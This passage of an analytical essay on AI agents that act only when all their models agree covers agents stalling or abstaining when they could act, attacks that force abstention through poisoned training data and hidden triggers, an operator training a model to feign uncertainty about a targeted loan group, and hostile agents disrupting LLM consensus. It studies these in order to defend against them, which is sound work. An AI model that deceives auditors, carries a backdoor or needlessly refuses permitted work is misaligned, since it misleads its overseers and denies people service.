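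The harm can be large. Suppose an agent's default is to carry out a plan, and its only alternative is to stop. The plan is 1,000 worse than stopping under nineteen models and 0.1 better under the twentieth. The agent carries out the plan, because the twentieth model alone is enough to prevent stopping from dominating the plan.

An installer can also influence the agent's choice by setting a default that the agent will leave. If the default is fallow, the agent may choose cover or millet, but if the default is early planting, it can only choose cover, because millet is 1.4 worse than early planting at p = 0.6. A firm that sells cover could therefore guarantee a sale by making early planting the default.

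A stricter rule can make this problem worse. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study choosers who leave the status quo only if the alternative's worst case is better than the status quo's best case. Early planting's best case is 4 and cover's worst case is 0.9, so a farm agent that used this rule with early planting as its default would plant early, even though cover is better under every model. The rule makes a default harder to remove the more its value varies between models, so fallow, which is worth 0 under every model, gets no extra protection.

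### Edited records, sown fields and bundled offers

Suppose the manipulator in the farm example sows the field overnight instead of editing a record, and clearing it would cost 1. Leaving the crop is worth between −0.5 and 4, so it dominates clearing the field. The agent therefore leaves the crop whatever default is recorded, as do the maxmin agent and the expected-value maximiser. If clearing the field cost only 0.3, the two options would be incomparable, and the agent would follow its recorded default. It would clear the field if that default was to return it to fallow, but not if it was to leave things as they are.

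A manipulator who can't change the default may still control how the agent receives offers. Suppose the farm has a second fallow field, and a supplier offers early planting on the first field and millet on the second as a single package. The package is worth 16p − 3, or between 1.8 and 6.6, so it is better than leaving both fields fallow under every model, and the agent accepts. If the supplier offered the two separately, the agent would sow the millet and refuse to plant early. The package leaves the farm better off than its default, but under the driest model it is worth 0.5 less than millet alone.

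The designer could require a separate test for every part of a package. But the agent would then also refuse bets that are worth taking only as a pair. A manipulator who wanted to keep the agent at its default could cause the same refusals by offering such bets one at a time.

### Why honest offers can't lead the agent downhill

Suppose nobody can change the default except by making an offer the agent accepts, and the agent values every offer correctly under each of its models. Each offer it accepts raises its expected value under every model, so however many it accepts, it ends up better off under every model than when it began. Unanimous preferences can't form a cycle for the same reason. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) gives this kind of protection as Bewley's reason for assuming inertia.

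The order of honest offers can still affect which option the agent ends up with. Cover and millet both dominate fallow, but neither dominates the other, so the agent keeps whichever it is offered first. A supplier can choose which one the farm grows by offering it first.

A series of edits can make the default worse under every model, even if no single edit does. Suppose the default is early planting with a subsidy of 0.2. Someone changes it to fallow, waits until the subsidy expires, and then changes it to early planting without the subsidy. Each new default is better than the previous one under some models and worse under others, so an auditor who checks only that the old default doesn't dominate the new one would approve both changes. Yet the final default is worth 0.2 less than the original under every model.

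### Protecting the default

One remedy is for the agent to store an approved default as a fixed reference point and compare every option with it, so later edits elsewhere have no effect. An auditor who compared the final default with this reference point would also catch the loss of 0.2.

A fixed reference on its own, though, weakens the protection against honest offers. Suppose the reference is fallow and the agent has accepted cover with a subsidy of 0.2. Millet also beats fallow under every model, so the agent could switch to it and later return to cover without the subsidy. It would still be better off than with fallow, but it would have lost 0.2. The designer can prevent this by requiring a new option to beat both the reference and the agent's current position.

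A reference can also become outdated. Leaving the field fallow does no harm in March, but by June it may mean ploughing up a healthy crop. So someone has to be able to update the reference, and a manipulator could target that person.

Another remedy is for the agent to repeat its calculation with each available option as the default and check whether it always reaches the same answer. It does when the options are fallow and cover, because cover dominates fallow, but not when they are fallow and early planting. In general, the agent reaches the same answer from every default only if one option dominates all the others, because it leaves a default only for an option that dominates it.

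The check therefore fails in exactly the cases where the agent needs a default, whether or not anyone has interfered. An agent that refused to act after every failed check would need another default for when it refuses. The check is more useful as an alarm, because a failure shows the operator that the default, not the models, determined the outcome. She should then find out who set the default and when. If the check fails on every other decision, she will probably stop investigating.

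The designer can also limit who may change the default, which matters partly because a default can carry information. In *On Deciding When to Decide*, Gilboa and Wang give the example of an employee who knows little about pensions and may be wise to keep the default on a form if a well-meaning administration set it to the most common choice. The employee loses that reason if someone who profits from the default chose it. Requiring two people to approve each change, and keeping a log that neither can alter, would make a hostile edit harder. Neither measure would stop someone from making the agent's models disagree.

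### Stopping the agent is easier than triggering it

The manipulator's other option is to change the models' forecasts, for example by corrupting their data. Changing one forecast is enough to stop an action that all of them favour, but triggering an action that none of them favour requires changing every one.

Suppose the agent has five models, and some interference reverses each one's verdict independently with a probability of 0.2. If all five favoured the action, the chance that the interference stops it is

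1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

If all five opposed it, the chance that the interference triggers it is

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%.

With twenty models, the chance of stopping the agent rises to about 99%, and the chance of triggering it falls to about one in a hundred trillion.

The second figure applies only when every model opposes the action. If four of the five models favour it, the interference has to reverse the fifth and leave the other four unchanged, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%. Interference is therefore much more likely to trigger an action that only one model opposed than one that they all opposed.

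Correlation between the models brings the two chances closer together. If the models share data or a training method, the same interference may affect all of them. The table assumes that the five models share a weakness in some fraction of cases, and that in those cases the interference reverses all of them with probability 0.2 and otherwise reverses none. In the remaining cases they respond independently.

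| Share of cases with a common weakness | Chance of stopping a unanimous action | Chance of triggering an action all five oppose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 63% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 10% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

A small amount of correlation hardly changes the chance of stopping the agent, but it makes triggering far more likely. If the models share a weakness in only 10% of cases, the chance of triggering is more than sixty times what it was with independent models. The designer can't count on the very low chance of triggering unless she has good evidence that her models fail independently.

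These calculations describe untargeted interference. An attacker who wanted to stop the agent would target the model that was easiest to mislead, since one disagreement is enough to stop it. Kalai and colleagues note that consensus sampling has the same weakness when the designer assumes only one model to be safe.

Stopping the agent is harmless only if its default is harmless. If an attacker makes early planting the default, the agent will normally still choose cover when it is available, because every model forecasts a gain from it. But corrupting just one model so that it no longer forecasts that gain is enough to make the agent plant early.

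### Attacks that cause abstention

Researchers have studied this kind of interference mainly in classifiers and groups of language models. These experiments don't test a full unanimity agent, which compares payoffs, has a default and makes a series of decisions, so they can only suggest how easily someone could manipulate one.

The closest parallel among classifiers is a neural network paired with a certifier, a program that checks whether the network would give the same answer for every slightly altered version of an input. If the certifier can't prove this, the network abstains and a fallback takes over. The check requires agreement across inputs instead of models. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) showed that an attacker could make this check fail on demand by corrupting the training data so that the network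 behaved normally except on inputs with a hidden mark.

The attack worked with corrupted examples equal to 1% of the training data. In one test on handwritten digits, the share of marked images that the certifier approved fell from 88.3% to 15.6%. For ordinary images it fell only from 87.5% to 86.6%, so a routine evaluation would probably have missed the attack. The largest fall in any of the experiments was 95 percentage points. Lorenz and colleagues adapted existing defences against hidden triggers, but these had little or no effect.

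The attack didn't always cause abstention. In one setting, the certifier still approved 93.6% of the marked images, but the network's average accuracy on such images was only 8.8%, so many of the approved answers must have been wrong. A certifier can confirm that a network would give the same answer to similar images, but not that the answer is right, just as models can all agree on a wrong answer.

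Forced abstention also costs money. If a is the share of cases in which the system abstains, the average cost per case is

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback.

Suppose the network costs 1 per case and sending a case to a human reviewer costs another 1,000. If an attacker raises the abstention rate from 1% to 95%, the average cost per case rises from 11 to 951. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that scans new software for malware. An attacker who made the scanner abstain on many apps could overwhelm the human reviewers and delay everyone's updates.

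An evaluation that treats every abstention as safe would miss this damage. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes counting an abstention that an attacker caused as a loss whose size depends on how far the attacker altered the input. Researchers have done less work on systems that choose which expert should handle a case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first study of how such systems withstand attack.

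*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) gives a more favourable result for abstention. It studies people who alter their own data to get a better decision, as a loan applicant might. A decision-maker who anticipates this and chooses the best policy for when to abstain never does worse than one who can't abstain, however large the loss from abstaining, because she could always choose never to abstain. This guarantee doesn't carry over to a unanimity agent, because it doesn't choose its policy that way. It keeps its default whenever its models disagree, even if manipulators are causing the disagreement and the default leads to a large loss.

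### Refusals that look like caution

The operator of a system may also want it to abstain. A lender that openly rejected a particular group of applicants might face an investigation for discrimination. If its model reported uncertainty about them instead, the lender could send them through a long review and wait for them to give up. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that an institution can train a model to report uncertainty about a chosen group without making its predictions less accurate.

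One experiment targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. Training pushed the model's confidence in the correct answer for these applicants towards 60%. Its answers about them were still right 94% of the time, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 92%. An auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong, but a lender that required, say, 70% confidence could refuse to decide on most of the group.

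An auditor may be able to detect the deception by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. Among predictions made with 60% confidence, about 60% should be right. Rabanser and colleagues designed an audit that makes this comparison on a reference set of cases. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the result without revealing its model. The audit took 0.42 seconds per case on the loan data, but 333 seconds per case for a larger model that estimated age from photographs of faces. At that rate, auditing a thousand photographs would take nearly four days.

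The audit works only if the reference set includes enough people from the targeted group. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed that group's cases from the set. A poor result doesn't prove bad intent, because a model's confidence can be wrong by accident.

An operator could abuse a unanimity agent more simply by adding a model that forecasts losses on loans to one group. The agent would decline those loans by default, and its records would show a real disagreement between models. An auditor would have no repayment data from the declined applicants to test the added model's forecasts, so she would need records from another lender that had served the same group.

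### Groups of language models

Experiments on groups of language models fit the idea that stopping is easier than steering. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to favour any particular number. A run succeeded if, within 50 rounds, all the honest agents settled on a number that one of them had held at the start.

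In tests by Berdoz and colleagues, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded even with no hostile agents. For the larger of the two models tested, a warning in the prompt that hostile agents might be present lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Success was rarer still when between one and four hostile agents joined a group of eight honest ones. Most failures came from running out of time, and groups seldom ended on an invalid result. The evidence is limited to 25 runs per setting and one hostile strategy. Because groups also failed often without hostile agents, sabotage can't explain all the delays.

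A simple filter can restore agreement. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar task to fifteen honest agents and several hostile ones. Before each round, the filter discarded the highest and lowest proposals, removing as many from each end as there were hostile agents. With four hostile agents, the success rate in ten trials rose from 30% to 100%. The filter worked just as well when it was set for more hostile agents than there were. But the hostile agents didn't know about the filter, and they always pushed towards extreme numbers, which it is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a subtler opponent could avoid the filter by proposing numbers within the honest range.

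The filter is also less suitable for a unanimity agent. Discarding outliers does no harm in the number game, where no answer is better than another, but in a real decision the outlier may be the only model that correctly predicts a disaster. An agent that ignored the model with the worst prediction would be using a quorum, and that model could no longer block a dangerous action.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

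*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to remove the opportunity to force abstention altogether. Its method, Reliable Consensus Sampling, starts in the same way as consensus sampling. The difference is that it keeps a record of each rejected output and its acceptance probability. If every round fails, it enters a "trace phase" instead of abstaining:

1. It selects the rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to the assumed number of safe models, s.
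2. For each of these, it sets aside the s lowest probabilities that any models gave the output, and adds up the rest.
3. It returns the output with the highest total.

The second step is meant to weaken hostile models that could block a good output by giving it a very low probability. The table compares the two methods. The middle column is 100% minus the other two.

| Method and conditions | Output from a safe model | Output from an unsafe model | No output |
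|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling, unsafe minority | 20.39% | 7.82% | 71.79% |
| Reliable version, unsafe minority | 82.88% | 17.12% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, unsafe models collude | 1.45% | 15.60% | 82.95% |
| Reliable version, unsafe models collude | 67.90% | 32.10% | 0% |

The new method produces an answer much more often, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. But it returns an answer from an unsafe model about twice as often. This may be a good trade if an unsafe answer is merely unhelpful, but abstaining in 72% of cases might be better if the answer could contain malicious code.

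The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The paper limits the risk to the sum of two terms. The first is the number of rounds, R, times the average risk of the safe models. The second is the chance of reaching the trace phase times the chance that this phase returns something unsafe. The paper treats the second term as negligible because the chance of reaching the trace phase shrinks as R grows. But the term is far from negligible in the experiments, because the new method reaches the trace phase exactly when ordinary consensus sampling would abstain, which happened in about 72% of cases.

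The experiments simulated the hostile models by altering the output probabilities of ordinary ones. An output counted as safe if it came from a safe model, regardless of its content. An attacker with full control of a real model might do better or worse than in these experiments.

The paper also sketches a compromise in which the system flips a coin after the last failed round to decide whether to abstain or enter the trace phase. An agent could use a similar rule to choose between its default and the best-supported alternative. The agent would be harder to stall, but when its models failed to agree, it would have a 50% chance of taking an action that at least one of them had not supported.

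## Why such agents stall, and what asking for help can fix

Even when nobody interferes with it, a unanimity agent can stall, meaning that it keeps to its default although a better option is available. This can happen because its plausible set is too wide, its default produces no information, its task is long, or it takes too long to decide. A mentor can help much more with some of these problems than with others.

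### Wide sets and uninformative defaults

*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) measures inertia by the range of prices over which an investor leaves her holdings alone, and shows that this range widens as her beliefs and attitudes to risk become more incomplete. The farm agent won't trade wet-season tickets at prices between 0.3 and 0.6. If its forecasts ranged only from 0.4 to 0.5, it would hold back only at prices between those two numbers.

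More records can narrow a set of plausible models that is too wide. The farm agent gets new weather records even when it leaves its fields fallow, but it learns nothing from them about a seed it has never sown.

Suppose the agent could sow a new seed in each of the next twenty seasons. The seed gains 5 a season under one model and loses 1 under another. The agent could sow it once and continue only if the first crop did well. That plan is worth 100 under the first model and −1 under the second, so an expected-value maximiser would try it even if it thought the first model had only a 2% chance of being right. The unanimity agent refuses because, under the second model, the seed is certain to be bad, so the trial loses 1 and its result has no value. The agent leaves the field fallow, learns nothing about the seed and faces the same choice next season.

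Making the trial free wouldn't be enough, because under the second model it would then be only as good as leaving the field fallow, and the agent needs it to be better under every model. The agent would run the trial if someone paid it slightly more than the trial costs. It could also learn from a neighbour's crop, or from a mentor who sowed the seed for it.

### Long tasks

Suppose an agent's models agree on the next step 98% of the time, and its default is to stop when they don't. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing a task of 100 steps without a stop is

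0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

About half of such tasks stop within the first 35 steps. For a 90% chance of finishing, the models would have to agree on about 99.9% of steps.

Steps in a real task are often not independent. If the models disagree about which of two databases is current, they may disagree at every step that uses one of them. The table shows how much this matters when the models agree on 98% of steps overall, as they do in every row.

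| Where the disagreements fall | Chance of 100 steps without a stop |
|---|---|
| Independently at each step | 13% |
| In runs that last five steps on average | 65% |
| At every step of 2% of tasks, and nowhere else | 98% |
| At exactly two steps of every task | 0% |

An average rate of agreement therefore says little about how many tasks an agent will finish. A designer has to measure complete tasks.

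The average rate of disagreement is more useful if the agent can ask a mentor and then continue. Two disagreements per hundred steps mean two questions per task on average, in every row of the table. When disagreements come in runs, one answer may settle several of them. Asking for help is therefore a good remedy for stalling on long tasks, provided someone is free to answer.

If an agent defaults to its current plan, it carries on instead of stalling when its models disagree halfway through, so it finishes more tasks but also completes more bad plans.

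### The time taken to decide

In a philosophical puzzle named after Jean Buridan, a donkey halfway between two equal bales of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. A unanimity agent wouldn't starve for that reason, because eating either bale dominates eating nothing. The agent only needs a tie-breaking rule. A more general problem, which Lamport (1984) identifies in *Buridan's Principle*, is that choosing between separate options based on a continuous quantity can take arbitrarily long.

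He places the bales at 0 and 1 on a line. A donkey that starts at either bale stays there. If its position after t seconds depends continuously on where it started, then for every t, some starting points leave it between the bales. The unanimity test is a choice of this kind, because early planting beats fallow if the lowest forecast is above one third, and the lowest forecast can be as close to one third as you like.

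Telling the agent to stop when it can't decide doesn't remove the problem. In Lamport's example, a driver at a railway crossing would still have to decide in time whether she could decide. But a driver heading for a tree can slow down as she approaches and stop before she hits it, though she may then sit there for a while. A designer can similarly have the agent move to a safe default before it starts to deliberate.

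Digital computers mostly avoid the problem because they store numbers as discrete values. It still occurs when a signal from an outside device arrives at an arbitrary moment. Lamport explains that the chance that a well-designed circuit has not settled falls exponentially with time, so waiting slightly longer makes that chance negligible.

Ordinary computation can cause much longer delays. An agent that tests 1,000 plans under twenty models, at a hundredth of a second per test, needs 200 seconds. If a mentor takes longer than that to answer, asking her can't help, and the designer has to reduce the number of plans or models, or pay for more computing power.

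### The pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an agent that uses a mentor to overcome its reluctance to try things. The agent starts with a countable list of models of the world and updates their posterior weights. At each step, it selects models from the highest weight down until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. If five models have weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, an agent with β = 0.9 keeps three of them, and one with β = 0.98 keeps four.

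The agent then looks for the policy π with the highest worst-case value over this set M:

maximise, over π, the minimum of V_ν(π) for ν in M,

where V_ν(π) is the expected discounted reward of π under model ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is maxmin. It discourages exploration, because an untested action usually has a low value under at least one well-supported model.

To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. It calculates what the mentor's policy would be worth in that world and defers to her if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount, which might be spread evenly between 0 and 2. In that case, if the mentor's policy is worth 0.9 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the agent defers with a probability of 20%. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is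 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent's lists include the true world and the mentor's true policy, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the value of hers, and its chance of deferring goes to zero. As long as her policy might be worth much more than its own, the agent keeps asking for help and seeing what her actions lead to. Its well-supported models come to agree about those results. The worst-case value of copying her then rises towards the true value, and since the agent maximises worst-case value, it does at least as well as she does.

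The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time.

These results don't establish how long any of this takes. Cohen and Hutter point out that nobody can give a general bound on the agent's losses, because some environments contain traps it can't recover from.

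### The pessimistic agent's safety guarantee

Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result. Take any event that has never happened, such as a particular disaster. Imagine a model that matches the true world until the event occurs and then forecasts zero reward for ever. If w is this model's prior weight, the chance that the agent never causes the event for the first time by its own action is at least

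1 − (1 − β)/w.

This bound has the same form as the one for Cohen and colleagues' imitator, with 1 − β in place of α and the disaster model in place of the true one. The agent's list of models only has to be broad enough to include one in which the disaster ends all reward, so nobody has to define the disaster for the agent.

Part of this argument carries over to a unanimity agent that keeps the same set of models. Under the disaster model, an option that immediately causes the event is worth 0, the lowest possible value. It can't dominate the default, so the agent won't switch to it. But the default may itself cause the event. In that case, the pessimistic agent would choose a policy with a better worst case, or ask the mentor if there was none, while a unanimity agent would stay with its default unless another option beat it under every model.

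The result about matching the mentor doesn't automatically apply here, because its proof depends on maximising the worst case. Suppose a unanimity agent's default is to ask the mentor, and asking carries no penalty. Doing what she would have done is then only as good as asking her, so it never dominates, and the agent may go on asking forever. If each question instead carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent can stop asking, but only in situations where all its models agree on what she would do, because acting alone then scores 0.1 higher than asking under every model.

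### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give rates in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has already asked about. It has no weighted list of world models.

At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps without catastrophe is the product of these chances. The agent never observes these chances, since in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened. The aim is for the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps to approach the mentor's as T grows, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero.

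To transfer what it learns, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, m(x) is what the mentor would do there, and L is a constant. In words, if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the effect on its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most L times the distance between the two situations.

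This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose there are 10,000 groups of situations, and the right action in one group reveals nothing about the others. Over a million steps, an agent asks about only 1,000 groups. It guesses in the rest and is wrong in about half of them, which leads to about 450,000 wrong actions. If each wrong action carries a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe on average, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have been perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run.

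They avoid this result by limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be. It must come from a known class that an ordinary learning program could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent runs such a program and checks each action it proposes. If the mentor has never chosen that action in a similar enough situation, the agent asks the mentor for help. The learning program keeps mistakes rare, and the check keeps each one small. As T grows, the agent's safety approaches the mentor's, and the rate at which it asks for help approaches zero.

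A later paper extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where their actions have lasting effects. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and without help nothing tells the agent which is which. With a mentor, both the agent's total shortfall in reward relative to her and its number of questions grow, apart from logarithmic and constant factors, no faster than

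T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The exponent is below 1, so the average shortfall and the rate of asking go to zero. They go there very slowly when n is large. The algorithm also asks at random at a rate set by this formula, so the table gives the minimum rate of asking.

| Dimensions (n) | Minimum share of steps with a question, in a run of a million | Length of run for a minimum of 1% |
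|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ steps |

With 100 dimensions, which is few for a camera image, the agent does little more than follow the mentor's instructions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that starting the agent with records of past decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions it asks. The algorithm also needs an exact measure of how far a new situation is from the old ones, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is an open problem.

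Unfamiliarity and disagreement are different reasons to ask for help. Several models trained on the same data may agree about a situation absent from that data. A unanimity agent would then act, while an agent that asks about unfamiliar situations would ask for help. If the situation is familiar but the models disagree, the unanimity agent holds back and the other agent may act. A designer could have an agent ask in both cases, but it would ask more questions.

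### When many agents ask at once

All these theorems assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. In practice, she needs time to read the question, and she may have other questions waiting.

Suppose 1,000 agents each ask two questions a day. If each answer takes two minutes, answering them all takes about 67 hours a day, which nine people on eight-hour shifts can handle if the questions arrive evenly. But if 800 agents meet the same problem within a few minutes, the last one waits nearly three hours for an answer. Hiring for the average number of questions therefore works only when the agents mostly run into problems independently.

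Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across the city. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos on social media showed taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

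Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. The trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International describes this as a check by a human. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed. In some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

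These cars were not unanimity agents, but the case shows how help can fail when one event leads a whole fleet to ask the same question. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it was starting out, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. The company doesn't explain what makes a car ask, how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted. It also has an interest in stressing how unusual the day was, since it is describing its own failure.

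Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The equivalent for a unanimity agent would be evidence that rules out the models causing the disagreement. This is better than telling the agent to ask less, because it leaves the check in place for other problems. An operator can also send one answer to every agent with the same question, although a wrong answer would then reach all of them too.

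What the agent does by default while it waits for help also matters. A car that pulls over before it asks can wait several minutes without blocking anyone, but a car that stops in a junction can't. But on a street full of stationary traffic, there may be nowhere to pull over.

### Does more data end the stalling?

Critics can object that requiring unanimity would paralyze an agent, because in any complicated setting at least one plausible model will rule out almost any action. In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic version of his own agent would need more observations before it started acting. He isn't sure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. He also says that nobody could run the agent as defined, because the calculations are too demanding.

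Defenders can reply that these agents stall less as data accumulate. The farm agent leaves its field fallow after 40 seasons of records but plants early after 160. The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues also asks for help less and less often. This is a good answer when the data are relevant to the question the models disagree on, the world stays much the same, and waiting does little harm.

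Waiting for data to settle the disagreement fails for the new seed, because the default never produces the relevant data. It also fails if the climate changes faster than the records build up, or if the models disagree about values instead of facts. Sometimes new information makes the models disagree more.

Data also can't rule out a model that fits every past record but predicts disaster from something nobody has tried. If one of the agent's plausible models predicts that sowing a new crop will permanently poison the soil, the agent won't sow it, even if the crop is harmless.

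A mentor can end this kind of stalling by sowing the crop once herself. If the soil survives, the agent can discard the model that predicted poisoning. But the mentor then takes the risk that the agent refused to take, and the theorems don't guarantee that her action is safe. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee excludes events that the mentor causes, and Plaut and colleagues judge the agent's safety only relative to the mentor's.

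## Whether the agent can be led into a sure loss

An agent that stalls only misses gains. More seriously, philosophers have argued that a trader can lead agents with incomplete preferences into a certain loss through a series of swaps, each of which the agents find acceptable. Such a series is called a money pump.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) illustrates the idea with a new professor who has three possible contracts. Whichever one she holds, she prefers one of the other two, and a corrupt dean charges her $20 for each swap. After three swaps she has her original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

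This money pump works only on an agent whose preferences run in a circle. Requiring unanimity never produces such preferences, though requiring only a quorum can. A unanimity agent might still be vulnerable to a different pump, which exploits options the agent can't rank.

### Two swaps and a fee

Suppose the farm agent had no inertia and chose arbitrarily between incomparable options. Its field is fallow, which is worth 0. A trader offers early planting instead, which is worth between −0.5 and 4, and the agent happens to accept. The trader then offers to return the field to fallow for a fee of 0.2. Accepting is 0.3 better than keeping early planting if the chance of a wet season is 0.3, but 4.2 worse if it is 0.6, so the options are again incomparable, and the agent happens to accept. Neither swap went against its preferences, yet under every model it is 0.2 worse off than if it had refused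 both.

The trader can repeat the two offers for as long as the agent keeps dealing. If the agent flips a fair coin at each offer, it pays the fee on about a quarter of them, so a hundred offers cost it about 5.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe a cycle of trades in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* in which the agent pays at a step it wants to take. In one example, a person can't rank bowling against a picnic, even if the tram fare to the picnic changes by ten cents. She could swap bowling for the picnic with the higher fare, pay five cents to get the lower fare, and then swap that picnic for bowling, which would leave her where she started but five cents poorer.

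Bales and colleagues leave this problem aside, but suggest that people might escape it by committing to plans or by taking their past choices into account. They defend a criterion called Competitiveness, which permits any action whose result is no worse than the alternatives' results in every state of the world. Competitiveness permits every swap in the cycle, so it can't prevent the money pump.

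The argument that such losses make incomplete preferences irrational depends on six premises:

1. Two options are incomparable, and remain so if either comes with a small fee.
2. An agent may choose either of two incomparable options.
3. What an agent may choose depends only on the options still ahead of it, and not on those it has given up.
4. The agent knows from the start which offers are coming.
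5. A rational agent doesn't knowingly pay for something it could have kept for free.
6. If some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational, even if the situation never arises.

The farm agent's preferences have a gap that survives small fees, since fallow and early planting stay incomparable under any fee below 0.5 on fallow or below 4 on planting. The agent must know the offers in advance because losing to a better-informed trader could reflect ignorance rather than bad preferences. The last premise matters more to a philosopher than to an engineer, who may not mind a money pump that nobody can set up.

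Even if all six are true, the two swaps don't quite establish the conclusion, because the agent's preferences don't force it to take the losing trades, only allow it to. It could refuse either offer, and if it refused only the second, the trader would only have exchanged early planting for fallow.

### Bewley's answer

Inertia blocks the money pump at the first offer. Early planting is worse than fallow at p = 0.3, so an agent whose default is fallow refuses to switch. If the agent's default were early planting, it would refuse to pay for fallow. In both cases the two options are incomparable, so the agent has to keep the one it has.

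Bewley relies on this answer only for unexpected offers. Each offer the agent accepts becomes its new default. His claim covers only choices that the agent will carry out, so its answers to a series of hypothetical questions could still be highly intransitive.

For offers that the agent foresees, the protection comes from choosing a plan that no other plan dominates. An agent that knows about both of the trader's offers has three plans:

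| Plan | Value under the plausible models |
|---|---|
| Refuse the first offer | 0 |
| Accept early planting and keep it | −0.5 to 4 |
| Accept early planting, then pay to return to fallow | −0.2 |

Refusing the first offer dominates swapping twice. The agent may choose to plant early, but it can't plan to pay for a fallow field.

The agent also has to carry out the plan it chose. If it accepted early planting, forgot why, and then chose arbitrarily between planting and paying a fee to leave the land fallow, the money pump would work after all. Inertia helps here too, because once a plan becomes the default, the agent keeps it unless another option dominates it.

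Suppose instead that the agent is unsure whether the second offer will come, and every model puts the chance at one half. The plan to plant early and pay to return to fallow if the offer comes is then worth between −0.35 and 1.9. Neither refusing the first offer nor planting and keeping the crop dominates this plan. An agent that considered only these three plans could therefore choose it, and if the offer came, the agent would pay 0.2 for the fallow field it had given up.

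Bewley's theory avoids this because it also allows random plans. The agent could flip a coin at the start, leave the field fallow on heads or plant early on tails, and refuse any later swap. That plan is worth between −0.25 and 2, depending on the model, and under every model it is worth 0.1 more than the bad plan. A designer who relies on undominated plans for protection therefore has to let the agent compare them with random ones.

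### A pump that forces the agent to pay

Gustafsson begins by asking which of the two swaps was the mistake, and constructs a stronger attack that leaves the agent no acceptable way to avoid paying.

By the time of the second swap, fallow without a fee is no longer available, and the agent picks one of two options it can't rank. If only the options still available matter, that choice can't be a mistake, so the first swap must be. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will do later, so the first swap is a mistake even if the agent would have refused the second.

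This leads to a precautionary rule that the agent shouldn't give up an option for a later choice that could leave it with a worse version of that option, unless the later choice could also leave it with something it prefers. Under this rule, the agent refuses early planting when it knows that the offer to return to fallow for a fee comes next. The rule protects it from the two-swap pump but exposes it to another one.

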